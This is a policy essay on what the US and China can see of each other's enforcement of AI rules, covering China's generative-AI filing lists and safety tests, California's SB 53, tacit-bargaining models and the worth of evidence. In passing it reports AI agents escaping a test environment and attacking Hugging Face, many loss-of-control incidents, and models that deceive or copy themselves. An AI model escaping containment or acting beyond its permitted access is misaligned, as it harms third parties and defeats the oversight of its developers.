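# What the United States and China Can See of Each Other's Enforcement of AI Rules

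## What there is to see of another country's AI rules

The United States and China build the world's most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and public authorities in both countries now regulate the companies that build them. China has issued national regulations on generative AI since 2023. In the United States, the binding rules on the most capable models come from states, led by California. Can each country tell whether the other is restraining its AI companies?

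Each government's willingness to keep its own restraints on AI depends partly on what it can see of the other's. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) argues that leaders who have no information about the other side's testing and safeguards will assume it has dropped safety in a race for the most powerful system. Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, doubts that the two countries can currently reach binding, enforceable agreements. He expects each to act on the risks for the sake of its own national security. If he is right, most of the important decisions will be domestic, and the two governments can most usefully share information about what each is doing.

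### The rules in question

China's main AI regulation is the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Provisional Measures for the Administration of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), which the Cyberspace Administration (CAC), the country's internet regulator, issued with six other national bodies in July 2023. It applies to services that generate text, pictures, audio or video for the public in China. Providers must keep prohibited content out of the output, use training data from lawful sources and protect users' personal information. Providers whose services could influence public opinion must also complete a CAC procedure called filing before opening those services to the public. The CAC and three other bodies published a further regulation in the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Notice on Promulgation of the Measures for Labelling AI-Generated or Composed Content*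 (2025). Since September 2025 it has required providers to mark what their systems generate with a label that people can see or hear and a hidden one in the metadata, the descriptive information stored inside the file.

The United States has no federal law of this kind. California's SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in full, applies to frontier developers, companies that train models above a set amount of computing power, and puts its heaviest duties on those with large revenues. They must publish a frontier AI framework, a document explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risk, and report the most serious incidents to the state. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act follows the same pattern. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a note from the law firm Wiley, reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed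 the final version in March 2026 and that it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois has approved a similar law, SB 315. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), found one large difference. Illinois requires outside audits, while California and New York only require developers to disclose how far they used outside evaluators.

### Text, compliance, enforcement and effect

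A foreign government trying to understand these rules could look for four things. The first is the text that a legislature or regulator has adopted. The second is compliance, which is what a company does to meet the rule. The third is enforcement, which is what a public authority does to make companies comply, through checks, refusals, orders, fines and lawsuits. The fourth is the effect, which is the difference all of this makes to how companies build, test and use their most capable systems. A rival ultimately cares about the effect, which is the hardest of the four to see.

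The text of the rules should be easy to find, since both the CAC and American legislatures post theirs online. But top leaders do not always know about published rules. "China has no guardrails, by the way," President Trump told CBS News in a November 2026 interview, according to Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'*. Four months earlier, Sheehan had written that China's AI regulations were the most extensive and detailed in the world. Trump may have meant guardrails against the gravest dangers, where the Chinese rules are much thinner, but he did not make that distinction.

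Outsiders can learn little from seeing a company comply with China's labelling rules. Anyone who can use a Chinese image generator can request a picture and look for the visible label, and anyone who has the file can read its metadata, which must contain the provider's name or code and a serial number. A missing visible label is weaker evidence of a breach than it appears, because providers may omit it when a user asks. The provider must then explain the user's labelling duties in the user agreement and keep logs for at least six months, but outsiders do not have those logs. The exception does not cover the hidden label in the metadata, so a file that lacks both labels is more suspicious, although metadata often disappears when somebody converts a file or uploads it elsewhere.

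If every picture carries both labels, however, a tester abroad learns that the company complies but learns nothing about enforcement. Officials do their checking out of public view, when companies hand over their labelling materials to file an algorithm with the authorities or go through a security assessment. App stores, which are also companies, must examine labelling materials when a developer submits an AI app. A tester in Washington could collect ten thousand correctly labelled images without learning whether an official had ever turned down a filing, or how the company handles the dangerous abilities of the model that made them.

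The same gap appeared in California with OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported in September that the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, had accused the company of failing to publish risk assessments it had committed to publishing, including on the danger of losing control of a model. An analyst in Beijing could also compare a company's promises with its website, but would end up with only a suspicion about compliance. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for penalties under SB 53, so even a well-founded accusation from a watchdog doesn't show that the state is enforcing the law.

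California did then act against OpenAI, but over a different matter. In July 2026, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others. Attorney General Rob Bonta served OpenAI with a subpoena in late September, announced in the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026), and sued on 16 November. The first page of the department's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* lists two statutes, one on unfair competition and one on public nuisance. It does not list SB 53, the state's frontier-model law, although California lawyers can base an unfair-competition claim on a breach of another statute. A foreign analyst who counted only cases brought explicitly under SB 53 could therefore miss this one.

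The suit also suggests how far a government can go in enforcing rules before it knows what effect enforcement has. The state alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, then refused to give detailed information about the full set of incidents. By the state's account, the company answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen outside communications. OpenAI disputes this. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the company had published detailed technical and independent reports since the attack and had dealt constructively with Bonta's office. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that he also said the suit singled out one company for a problem every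 major laboratory had found. The state's claims may not hold up in court. But if the state is even roughly right, an authority with subpoena power over a company in its own territory cannot yet say how often that company's systems have escaped control, and the Chinese government, reading the same filings, is in a worse position to know.

Companies can also comply without any enforcement. California's legislature noted in SB 53 that the major developers were already publishing frontier AI frameworks voluntarily, and CSIS observes that the state bills that became law were the modest ones, which mirror existing industry practice. A framework on a company's website is poor evidence of enforcement, since the company would probably have published much the same document without the law.

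Both sets of rules leave out some of the activity that a rival would most want to know about. China's 2023 measures exempt companies and research institutions that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in China. A laboratory that kept its strongest model for its own research would fall outside them, although other Chinese laws would still apply to it. SB 53 covers models that a developer uses only internally, but its definition of catastrophic risk excludes the lawful activity of the federal government, and the law does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract. Even if California fully enforced SB 53, Beijing might learn little from it about what American companies build for the Pentagon.

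### Observation and verification

Much of what one government learns about the other's rules comes from observation, which means receiving information about the other side's conduct, whether or not it can check that information. Verification means confirming the information in a way the other side does not control. A Chinese official who reads an American company's framework is observing, and so is an American diplomat who hears from a Chinese counterpart that the regulator tests for some danger. If the diplomat's government then downloads an open-weight model, one whose parameters the developer has published, and tests it on its own computers, it can verify how that model behaves, but the test does not verify that a Chinese regulator did anything about it.

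Sheehan treats the official talks between the two countries as a form of observation, though he does not use that word. He writes that Americans cannot take a Chinese assurance at face value, but that it often becomes clear in conversation whether the other side has thought hard about a risk. He considers this useful for predicting what the other side might do, but says explicitly that it does not guarantee action. A delegation that can discuss a test in detail has shown that it understands the test, but not that anyone in its country has to pass it.

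California's SB 53 penalizes large developers for materially false or misleading statements about how they carry out their own frameworks, which gives an American reader some reason to believe what they publish. That reason is weaker for a reader in Beijing, who must also believe that an American prosecutor would bring the case and an American court would hear it fairly. The law also tells the state's Department of Technology to consider, in its yearly advice on which companies the law should cover, whether outsiders could verify that a company falls within the definition. Such checks would establish only whether the law applies to a company. For now, the definition depends on the computing power used in training, which the developer knows and everyone else has to estimate.

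Embassies follow another country's new AI regulations and report home. Intelligence services gather information secretly, but a government may be unable to cite what they learn in negotiations without exposing the source. Government test institutes run models directly. The American one, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has agreements with five US companies, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, to evaluate their models before release. Think tanks such as Carnegie and CSIS read the rules closely and compare them, and journalists report on enforcement cases.

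Translators matter because many American officials and company lawyers will read the Chinese rules only in English. One English version of the 2023 measures is on the website of AppInChina, a business that helps foreign developers publish apps in China. Where the Chinese text requires a provider to obtain a person's consent before using personal information in training data, that version has "content" instead of "consent". A careful reader will guess the intended word, so the mistake probably does no harm. A less obvious error could lead a foreign government to look for breaches of a duty that does not exist, or to miss breaches of one that does.

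### Where the two systems do not match

Seven national bodies, led by the CAC, issued China's 2023 measures. Chinese officials who talk to Washington about AI speak for the government that wrote the rules and enforces them, even if local offices do much of the daily work. (The 2025 labelling notice went out to provincial internet, telecommunications, police and broadcasting authorities.) American officials do not, because the binding laws are state laws, and the federal government has spent more than a year trying to get rid of many of them. According to CSIS, a July 2025 plan recommended limiting AI funding for states with burdensome AI rules, an executive order that December set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and in March 2026 the administration asked Congress to override them. Washington's own arrangements with companies are voluntary. After Anthropic's Mythos model,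 reportedly able to find thousands of software vulnerabilities by itself, alarmed the White House in April 2026, the administration settled in June on a framework under which companies may choose to give the government access to models before release.

If Beijing asks Washington whether America enforces its frontier-model rules, it is asking a government that does not administer them and would like some of them gone. Federal officials may not have the facts, because California's authorities may pass incident reports on to the federal government but SB 53 does not require them to. The law could also lose its effect, since by its own terms it does not apply where federal law overrides it. Chinese officials would be sensible to somewhat discount any reassurance based on SB 53.

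Bonta, however, is openly fighting the White House and has little reason to stage a lawsuit for its benefit. His department says it has opposed three federal attempts to block state regulation of AI. His court filings are public, and the company he is suing has a strong incentive to contest them. Outsiders have less evidence of this kind about Chinese enforcement, because the regulator that runs the filing system is also a main source of news about how well it works. A suspicious reader in Beijing may still doubt that a California prosecutor is independent.

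The two systems also regulate different dangers. The 2023 Chinese measures open their list of duties with "socialist core values" and a ban on content that incites subversion, endangers national security or damages the national image. Sheehan traces this to the early aim of Chinese AI regulation, which was to keep AI from upsetting existing controls on online information. In his view, the regulation has since broadened, with strict rules for companion chatbots and emerging safeguards for AI agents. The American state laws focus on catastrophic risks. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than a billion dollars of damage because a model helps with weapons of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes control. The RAISE Act uses the same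 definition, according to *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, a comparison of the two laws by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

This limits what either side learns even when it sees the other's enforcement clearly. If the CAC punishes a chatbot company for political content, Washington can conclude that the CAC has inspectors and is willing to use them, but not that anyone checked whether the chatbot would help a user make a pathogen. The state laws do address dangers that could cross the Pacific, but a Chinese official used to a regulator that reviews a service before the public can use it will find no such review in SB 53. Under that law, a developer publishes its own assessment and releases the model.

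China does have a national document that deals with weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. A national standards committee issued the AI Safety Governance Framework in 2024 and revised it in 2025. The framework is voluntary guidance. Its ideas may appear in later standards or regulations, but a company that ignores it breaks no law, so Washington has very little enforcement of it to look for.

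## How good the evidence must be for mutual restraint

No treaty obliges the United States or China to regulate its AI companies. If each keeps some restraints in place partly because the other does, they are engaged in what political scientists call tacit bargaining. George Downs and David Rocke, in *Tacit Bargaining and Arms Control*, define this as a state's attempt to influence another state's policy through its own behaviour rather than diplomacy. For instance, a state at war might refrain from using chemical weapons, hoping its enemy will do the same. Downs and Rocke add that governments can bargain tacitly while they are also talking, and that the idea explains more when they rely more on actions.

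The economist Thomas Schelling complained in *Reciprocal measures for arms stablization* (1960) that officials still pictured disarmament as the negotiation of explicit, detailed agreements, even though rivals could also limit an arms race tacitly. He and Morton Halperin published a book on the subject, *Strategy and Arms Control*, the following year. As the Cold War ended, researchers at Stanford University's Center for International Security and Arms Control (1998) considered replacing treaties with "reciprocal unilateral measures", in which each side acts on its own and expects the other to respond in kind. They worried that long treaty negotiations could not keep up with arms cuts the two sides could now make quickly.

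This kind of restraint works best when the other side can see it. In 1985 the physicist Richard Garwin suggested that the United States temporarily halve its nuclear forces and invite the Soviet Union to follow within six weeks. Half the submarines would go to the Antarctic, half the bombers into storage, and half the Minuteman missile silos under 20 metres of earth, in mounds that a satellite could have photographed. An AI company's tests of a model for dangerous abilities produce nothing comparable to photograph.

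### Why lapses have to be noticed

Analysis of mutual restraint usually starts with the prisoners' dilemma, a game in which each player does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both held back. Both race if they play only once, but in repeated play each may hold back because racing now would lead the other to race later. Fearon, a political scientist, notes in *Arming and Arms Races* that scholars have commonly used the repeated game to model arms races, treating its cooperative outcomes as arms control agreements.

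In tit-for-tat, the best-known strategy for the repeated game, a player starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move. Lipson points out in *International Cooperation in Economic and Security Affairs* that its stability depends on prompt retaliation, and a government cannot retaliate against a lapse it has not noticed. In *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, Oye (1985) calls the ability to tell cooperation from defection "recognition and control capabilities" and treats it as one of the conditions that affect whether states cooperate.

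*Arms Races and Cooperation*, by Downs, Rocke and Siverson, names four things that can spoil that ability: strategic misrepresentation, imperfect intelligence, problems of interpretation and problems of control. All four are easy to find in AI regulation. A regulator could exaggerate how closely it checks companies. The results of a safety test may never leave the company's servers. An unlabelled image may breach the Chinese rules or be a lawful exception. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the company had lost control of them, so a foreign government would have been wrong to take the attack for American policy.

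### A game with hidden lapses

To work out how often a government would have to catch lapses for restraint to hold, suppose that each government decides once a year whether to enforce its AI rules or quietly let its companies off. If both enforce, each receives a payoff of R. If both let their companies off, each receives P. A government that secretly lapses while the other enforces receives T, where T > R > P. Each government values next year's payoff at a fraction δ of this year's, where δ is between 0 and 1.

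The other side notices a lapse with probability q. In a year when nobody has lapsed, a false alarm occurs with probability f. Either one ends restraint for good, and from then on both governments race. Racing for ever is worth

W = P/(1 − δ).

While restraint lasts, its value V is this year's payoff plus the discounted value of next year, when restraint will have survived unless there was a false alarm:

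V = R + δ[(1 − f)V + fW].

Subtracting W from both sides and rearranging gives the amount a government loses when restraint collapses:

V − W = (R − P)/(1 − δ(1 − f)).

A government that lapses receives T this year. Restraint then survives with probability 1 − q and collapses with probability q, so a lapse is worth T + δ[(1 − q)V + qW]. Enforcing the rules is at least as good as lapsing when

δ(q − f)(V − W) ≥ T − R.

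The right-hand side is the immediate gain from cheating. The left-hand side is the extra risk of collapse that the cheat brings on itself, multiplied by what a collapse would cost. Putting in the value of V − W gives the condition for restraint to hold:

q ≥ [(1 − δ)(T − R)/δ + f(T − P)]/(R − P).

The condition covers repeated cheating as well as a single lapse, because a government that cheats every year faces the same choice each time.

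Suppose a country gets 3 a year when both sides show restraint (R), 1 when both race (P), and 5 when it lapses while the other holds back (T). Suppose also that a payoff next year is worth 0.9 of the same payoff today (δ) and that there are no false alarms. Lasting restraint is then worth 30 in total, and lasting racing is worth 10. A lapse gains 2 this year, but if it is discovered, both sides race from next year on, and the country loses 20, which is worth 18 today. A lapse therefore brings no net gain if the chance of discovery is at least 2/18, or one in nine.

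If f is 0.05, q must be at least 0.21, roughly double the requirement without false alarms. False alarms raise the requirement because restraint is worth less when it may collapse anyway, and because a government that complies runs some of the same risk as one that cheats. Even if neither side ever lapsed, there would be about a 40% chance of a false alarm ending the arrangement within ten years.

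The weight on the future, δ, matters even more. With δ = 0.6 and no false alarms, q must be at least 0.67. A government might discount the future this heavily if it expected the AI race to be decided within a few years. If δ falls below 0.5 with these payoffs, even certain detection is not enough. The table shows how the requirement changes with each quantity, keeping R at 3 and P at 1.

| Weight on next year (δ) | False-alarm probability (f) | Payoff from a lapse (T) | Lowest sufficient detection probability (q) |
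|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | 3.5 | 0.03 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 5 | 0.11 |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 5 | 0.21 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 9 | 0.33 |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 9 | 0.53 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 5 | 0.67 |
| 0.6 | 0.05 | 5 | 0.77 |

A more suspicious government catches more lapses but also raises more false alarms. With T = 5, each percentage point added to the false-alarm rate f raises the detection rate q that restraint requires by two points. Treating a new sign as proof of a lapse therefore helps only if the sign turns up more than twice as often after a lapse as without one. Missing metadata on a Chinese image would probably fail that test, since files lose their metadata for many innocent reasons.

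Political scientists have built fuller versions of this game. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) model one state that may arm in secret and another that may monitor it. They also find that detection must be good enough relative to the temptation to cheat. Their main version has no false alarms, and they say that a modest rate of them would not change the results qualitatively, but that a higher rate makes a deal harder to sustain because a state might be punished for complying.

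The simple game assumes that a government learns of a lapse within a year. If δ is 0.6 and the news arrives a year late, the cheat loses only 1.8 in today's terms even if discovery is certain, which is less than the 2 it gained, so restraint fails. The game also assumes that each lapse brings a one-year gain, after which everything returns to normal. But a company that used a year without supervision to train a much stronger AI system would still have the system afterwards. In Coe and Vaynman's game, by contrast, secret arming may succeed, and a state that succeeds is stronger from then on. The faster arming works and the more it shifts the balance of power, the more closely the other side has to watch.

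Governments are also unlikely to do anything as crude as racing for ever after one alarm. Downs and Rocke simulated a milder policy, cautious reciprocity, in which a state answers a cooperative gesture with a smaller one. A milder response does less damage after a false alarm but also deters less. The simulation included a bias in how states perceive each other. Downs and Rocke wrote that a larger bias would make tacit bargaining almost impossible, and that it would be historically naive to assume a smaller one.

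Finally, the game treats each country as a single player whose payoffs the other knows. But in the United States, a state attorney general may enforce the rules while the federal government negotiates. Neither government knows how tempting a lapse looks to the other. That uncertainty makes each worry about what it would lose by keeping its rules while the other dropped them, a payoff that is not in the formula. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, argue that states may refuse to limit their own AI for this reason.

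### What a piece of evidence is worth

Much of the evidence that reaches a rival would look the same whether or not anyone enforced the rules, so the rival could miss a lapse. The useful measure of evidence is its diagnostic value, which is how much more likely the evidence is if the rule is enforced than if it is not.

Suppose an American analyst thinks there is a 50% chance that a Chinese regulator applies a strict test to AI services. She picks a service that is already in use and finds it on the regulator's published list. The probabilities in this example are invented. Under a strict regulator, which chases companies that have not filed, the service would be on the list with probability 0.95. Under a lax one, the probability would be 0.90, because most companies would file anyway. By Bayes' rule, the new probability that the regulator is strict is

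(0.5 × 0.95)/(0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.90) ≈ 0.51.

She has learned almost nothing from the list entry, because it is only about 1.06 times as likely under a strict regulator as under a lax one. Suppose she instead reads an announcement that the regulator has refused a service. If a strict regulator would publish a refusal in a given year with probability 0.20 and a lax one with probability 0.02, the refusal is ten times as likely under a strict regulator, and the same calculation raises her belief that the regulator is strict from 50% to about 91%.

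If an analyst starts out 50% confident that a regulator is strict, a year with no published refusal lowers her confidence only to about 45%. Even a strict regulator would usually publish none, perhaps because it settles problems privately before it would have to refuse a company's application. The absence of refusals is therefore weak evidence of laxity, and treating it as a warning sign would produce many false alarms.

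It would take 43 independent list entries to shift her belief as far as one refusal, and even that many would be enough only if she had the two probabilities right. If a lax regulator would really have listed 95% of services, she would learn nothing from all 43 entries. It is hard to see how anyone in Washington could estimate such a figure to within five percentage points. Her conclusion from a refusal is less sensitive to this kind of mistake. If a lax regulator would publish a refusal with probability 0.05 instead of 0.02, her belief would still rise to 80%.

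The analyst's starting estimate also matters. A distrustful official who puts the chance of a strict regulator at 10% would raise it to about 53% after one refusal, but would hardly change it after a list entry. These figures also assume that the regulator isn't trying to impress a foreign audience. A lax regulator that knew Washington was counting refusals might publish one for show. If that raised the probability of a refusal from a lax regulator from 0.02 to 0.10, the analyst who started at 50% would end at only 67%.

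### Reassurance and secrecy

Coe and Vaynman explain why a government that wants to be believed often won't show its rival more. Monitoring has to reveal enough to assure the other side of compliance, but not so much that the other side would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the deal. When no level of openness meets both requirements, the two sides can't reach a deal, even if both would prefer one to an arms race.

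Their clearest case is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had suspended its programmes to build weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspectors. To be sure that the weapons were gone, inspectors had to enter Saddam Hussein's palaces and question the security office that had hidden the programmes. That office also guarded Saddam. The United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign of guilt, but it was weak evidence, because a regime with nothing left to hide also had a strong reason to obstruct inspectors.

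Other rivals avoided the problem by limiting only what they could see without inspections. Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit large warships, which took years to build and which spies and newspapers could easily count. They reached no such agreement on air forces, because a factory making civilian aircraft could soon switch to making bombers, and only intrusive inspections could have distinguished the two. Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have shown how poorly armed it was.

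Inspecting AI is much more like inspecting an aircraft factory than a battleship. The same company, chips and staff may serve ordinary customers and build something dangerous, so an inspector would have to look closely to tell the difference, and would see some of the company's most valuable secrets. A full report on whether a model can help with cyberattacks might reassure a rival that the tests were serious, but it might also show the rival which attacks the model can carry out and how to get past its safeguards. Better monitoring technology doesn't necessarily solve this, because satellites and AI that help a state check compliance can also help it spy, as Vaynman argued in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021).

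The problem is probably worse for China. Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be riskier for a state that controls its press and hides much of what it does than for one where civilian firms own the relevant sites and reporters already cover them. During the Cold War, American officials thought their country's openness put them at a disadvantage, so they pushed for cooperative monitoring, which the Soviet Union resisted. Beijing is now in a similar position to Moscow's, because it can read California's court filings for free, while Washington would have to ask for the Chinese equivalent.

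Sometimes a narrower check solves the problem. In the early 1980s, American negotiators asked for inspections "anytime anywhere" to enforce a ban on intermediate-range missiles, but later decided they could not accept such inspections of their own sites. The 1987 treaty allowed more limited ones. At one Soviet factory, a sensor would show whether a departing missile was banned without revealing the technical details of permitted missiles. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, and Baker and colleagues look for AI equivalents, but say many of the technologies do not exist yet.

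However, some useful evidence gives away very little. A regulator can publish a refusal by naming only the service and the rule it failed. That might embarrass the company, and perhaps the regulator, but it would not show a foreign laboratory how to build anything. Published refusals also changed the analyst's view most in the invented example.

### When partial evidence is enough

The game assumes that each government would drop its rules if nobody were watching, but Sheehan expects each country to act on AI risks for its own security. A government that fears losing control of its own companies' models, or an attack by its own citizens using them, has reasons to test those models whatever its rival does. In the formula, T is then no larger than R. If there are also no false alarms, the required q falls to zero, and restraint holds even if neither side can see the other's enforcement.

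Thin evidence can matter even to governments that are less self-sufficient than this. In *Arms Races and Negotiations*, Baliga and Sjöström describe states with different appetites for arms. A "normal" state arms only if it is almost sure that its opponent will, so evidence only has to remove that near-certainty. The official whose estimate that the regulator was strict rose from 10% to 53% after one refusal would no longer be almost sure that the regulator was lax. A "fairly tough" state prefers to match what it expects its opponent to do, and it gains the most from better information. Coe and Vaynman also defend imperfect monitoring. They point out that the nuclear deal with Iran left out the military bases where some weapons work had reportedly taken place, and argue that a deal with perfect transparency might have been too dangerous for Iran to accept.

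Some evidence counts against the view that AI rules serve each country regardless of what its rival does. Baker and colleagues wrote in 2025 that American and Chinese lawmakers both appeared to be retreating from more ambitious AI rules for fear of falling behind the other country. If the view were right, that fear should not have mattered so much. Baker and colleagues also note that for some risks, one side's compliance could put it at a disadvantage while doing little to reduce the danger. If a terrorist can get help with a weapon from either country's AI systems, strict safeguards in only one country do little to protect anyone.

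The disagreement therefore depends on how much safety a country gains from its own rules when the other has none. A chatbot that harms its users does most of its damage at home, so a government has good reason to regulate it without any assurance from abroad. Its own rules protect it much less from a dangerous model that anyone in the world can use. The evidence a government needs also depends on how much it gives up through restraint. Testing a model before release may delay a company by a few weeks, and a government could keep such a rule with quite weak evidence of its rival's restraint. The same evidence would probably not persuade it to hold back a model that it expected to give it a decisive lead.

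## China's published lists of filed AI services

An American official who wants to know whether China applies its AI rules can start with a list on the CAC's website. Since April 2024, the CAC has published the names of generative AI services that have completed its filing procedure. The list identifies the companies, and the CAC now adds new services about every two months. But officials review the services out of public view, so an entry's value as evidence of enforcement depends on what the filing procedure requires.

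### Who has to file

As the Chinese law firm Han Kun (2023) notes, the 2023 measures also cover companies that offer generative AI through an application programming interface (API), which lets one company's software call another company's model. Services must file if they have "public opinion attributes or social mobilization capabilities". A 2018 regulation had already applied this phrase to forums, chat rooms, live streaming and similar services, and to any other service that gives the public a channel for opinions or could move people to take a particular action.

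Officials seem to read the test much more broadly than its literal wording, which would leave out many AI products, such as menu translation apps that are unlikely to mobilise the public. *What is China's AIGC Filing?* (Sabio, 2026) lists coding assistants, customer-service bots, image generators and voice assistants in cars among the products that may need to file. Sabio wrote the guide for AppInChina, which has a commercial reason to describe the duty broadly, but other evidence supports him. For example, Mercedes-Benz's sales company in China has filed its virtual assistant.

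Article 2 of the measures exempts organisations that do not offer generative AI to the public in China. The CAC's first draft, from April 2023, did not clearly include this exemption. *平衡与发展* ("Balance and Development"), a Han Kun commentary by 段, 蔡 and 金 (2023), explains that the CAC added it after public comments. According to the commentary, the exemption greatly reduced the compliance burden on companies still developing models and reassured companies that wanted AI tools only for their own staff.

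Because of the exemption, the list leaves out models that laboratories keep for their own use. It can also leave out a chatbot that a Chinese company offers only to Americans, so U.S. officials cannot assume that a Chinese service popular in the United States has gone through the review.

### Filing, registration and the older algorithm filing

China has three separate procedures, and English-language reports often call all of them "registration".

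The oldest list comes from algorithm filing, which began in 2022 with rules on recommendation algorithms and later extended to software that generates or alters images, sound and text. *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, a guide for local companies from Guangzhou's industry and information technology bureau, explains the process. The company submits its identity documents on a CAC website, then a signed commitment, an account of how it manages algorithm safety, a safety self-assessment and a text for publication. For recommendation algorithms, the deadline is ten working days after the service starts, so the public may already be using the service when the company files. The published text covers the algorithm's basic principle, how it runs, where the company uses it and for what purpose. A foreign reader can therefore learn more about how a system works from this text than from the newer list, though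 only in the company's own words.

The second is the generative AI filing that the 2023 measures introduced, which companies must complete before launch. The third, registration, is for an application that directly calls a model somebody else has filed. A provincial internet office handles registration, and the company does not have to submit a safety assessment report. A product can need more than one procedure. *China Trends and Developments* (Yin, Deng and colleagues, 2026), written by lawyers at Fangda Partners, gives the example of a product that combines generative AI with search and ranking algorithms. The generative part needs the generative AI filing, and the search and ranking algorithms need algorithm filings.

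The boundary between filing and registration isn't exact. According to Mondaq's *企业AI备案了吗？* ("Has your company's AI been filed?"), an August 2026 article for businesses, a company that writes its own prompts for a filed model or connects it to a database normally needs only to register. It should look to the filing procedure if it retrains the model so heavily that it ends up controlling a separate one, or if it runs an unfiled open-weight model on its own servers and offers it to the public. No public rule sets how much retraining requires filing. Two companies with similar products could therefore appear on different lists, and a foreign reader could not tell whether one had chosen the easier route.

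### From application to filing number

Under the Guangzhou guide, a company seeking a generative AI filing starts by telling the provincial internet office, which supplies the form. The company then tests its own service and prepares the documents, including a safety assessment report, its rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords, its test questions, the user agreement and the privacy policy.

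The company also gives officials test accounts with and without its additional content filters. Officials can use the unfiltered account to see what the model itself produces and the filtered one to see how much the filters stop. Foreigners who test the public version get only filtered answers, so they could mistake a model with a good filter for one that produces acceptable answers without it.

The provincial office reads the documents and runs its own technical tests. If it is not satisfied, it tells the company what to change, and the company revises its documents or adjusts the model and tries again. Once satisfied, the office passes the application to the CAC in Beijing, which reviews the documents again and carries out a technical review. A service that passes the CAC's review receives a filing number, and one that fails has to start the filing again.

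Other national bodies may also take part. *Beijing's First Foreign-Invested Enterprise's Large Model Passes State Filing* (Beijing Municipal Government, 2025) reports that the city government recommended the Mercedes-Benz assistant, which then passed a review by several national authorities, including the CAC's parent office. The assistant uses a model from the owner of Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok.

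Companies give officials far more information than the public sees. Yin and colleagues list risk management, data protection, technical documentation, record-keeping, human oversight and content moderation among the subjects companies must disclose. They add that products relying on foreign online services usually face a more cautious review, partly because those services are outside Chinese jurisdiction and often lack the controls China requires. Sabio warns that a foreign company may find out too late that its overseas model or corporate structure cannot go through the process.

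### The test a service must pass

The tests come from TC260-003, a technical document that China's national cybersecurity standards committee issued in February 2024, and from its successor, the national standard GB/T 45654-2025, in force since November 2025. The "T" in "GB/T" means the standard is recommended, not compulsory. But Guangzhou asks companies for the documents the standard calls for, such as lists of blocked keywords and test questions, so a company that ignored the standard would probably struggle to file.

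TC260-003 lists 31 risks in five groups: content that violates "socialist core values", discrimination, commercial wrongdoing, violations of other people's rights, and answers too unreliable for a specialised use such as medicine. A company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering all 31 risks. It tests the model on at least 1,000 of them, drawn at random, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable.

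Two smaller banks of at least 500 questions each test refusals. The first contains questions that the service should refuse, and the service must refuse at least 95% of a sample of 300 or more. The second contains questions that the service should answer, including some about China's political system and history, and the service may refuse no more than 5% of these. Without the second bank, a company could pass by building a chatbot that refused to discuss politics at all.

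In the 1,000-question test, a service that gives unacceptable answers to 8% of such questions will pass about 99 times in 100, while one that gives them to 12% will pass about 3 times in 100. A regulator that repeated the test honestly would therefore catch most services that were much worse than the rule allows. However, the company writes its own question bank, and an easy bank would make a bad service look good. The list doesn't show whether officials use the company's questions or their own.

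A 10% tolerance may be reasonable for rude or inaccurate answers, but it would be far too loose for instructions on making a pathogen, where one usable answer in a thousand could matter. None of the 31 risks is about weapons of mass destruction. TC260-003 separately tells providers to watch for models that deceive people or copy themselves, and for people using models to write malware or make biological or chemical weapons, but it sets no question bank or pass rate for these dangers. A service's place on the list is therefore much better evidence that it was tested for political content than that it was tested for these dangers.

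Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) translated the national standard into English as *Cybersecurity Technology*. At the start, the translators note that the final text covers best practices, such as keeping personal information and unlicensed copyrighted works out of training data, much more fully than an earlier draft. They doubt that China can enforce the stricter parts when its AI companies compete so fiercely and replace their models so quickly.

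### What the lists contain

Each entry in the first list, which the CAC announced on 2 April 2024, had four main fields, according to DataGuidance's *China*: the model's name, the organisation that filed it, its territory and its filing number. Later records hold somewhat more. For *Seeking the next DeepSeek*, the consultancy Trivium China gathered every record the CAC had released by April 2025 into a spreadsheet. It also has columns for the approval date, whether the tool serves businesses or consumers, the app or website that contains it, and sometimes a very short description. Some of these columns come from the older algorithm filings.

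The format of a filing number shows which procedure it was issued under. Generative AI filing numbers combine a place, a name and a string of digits, as in Beijing-MathGPT-20231016, while algorithm filing numbers have only digits. Products already in use must display the model's name and number prominently or on their details page, so anyone can check an app against the list.

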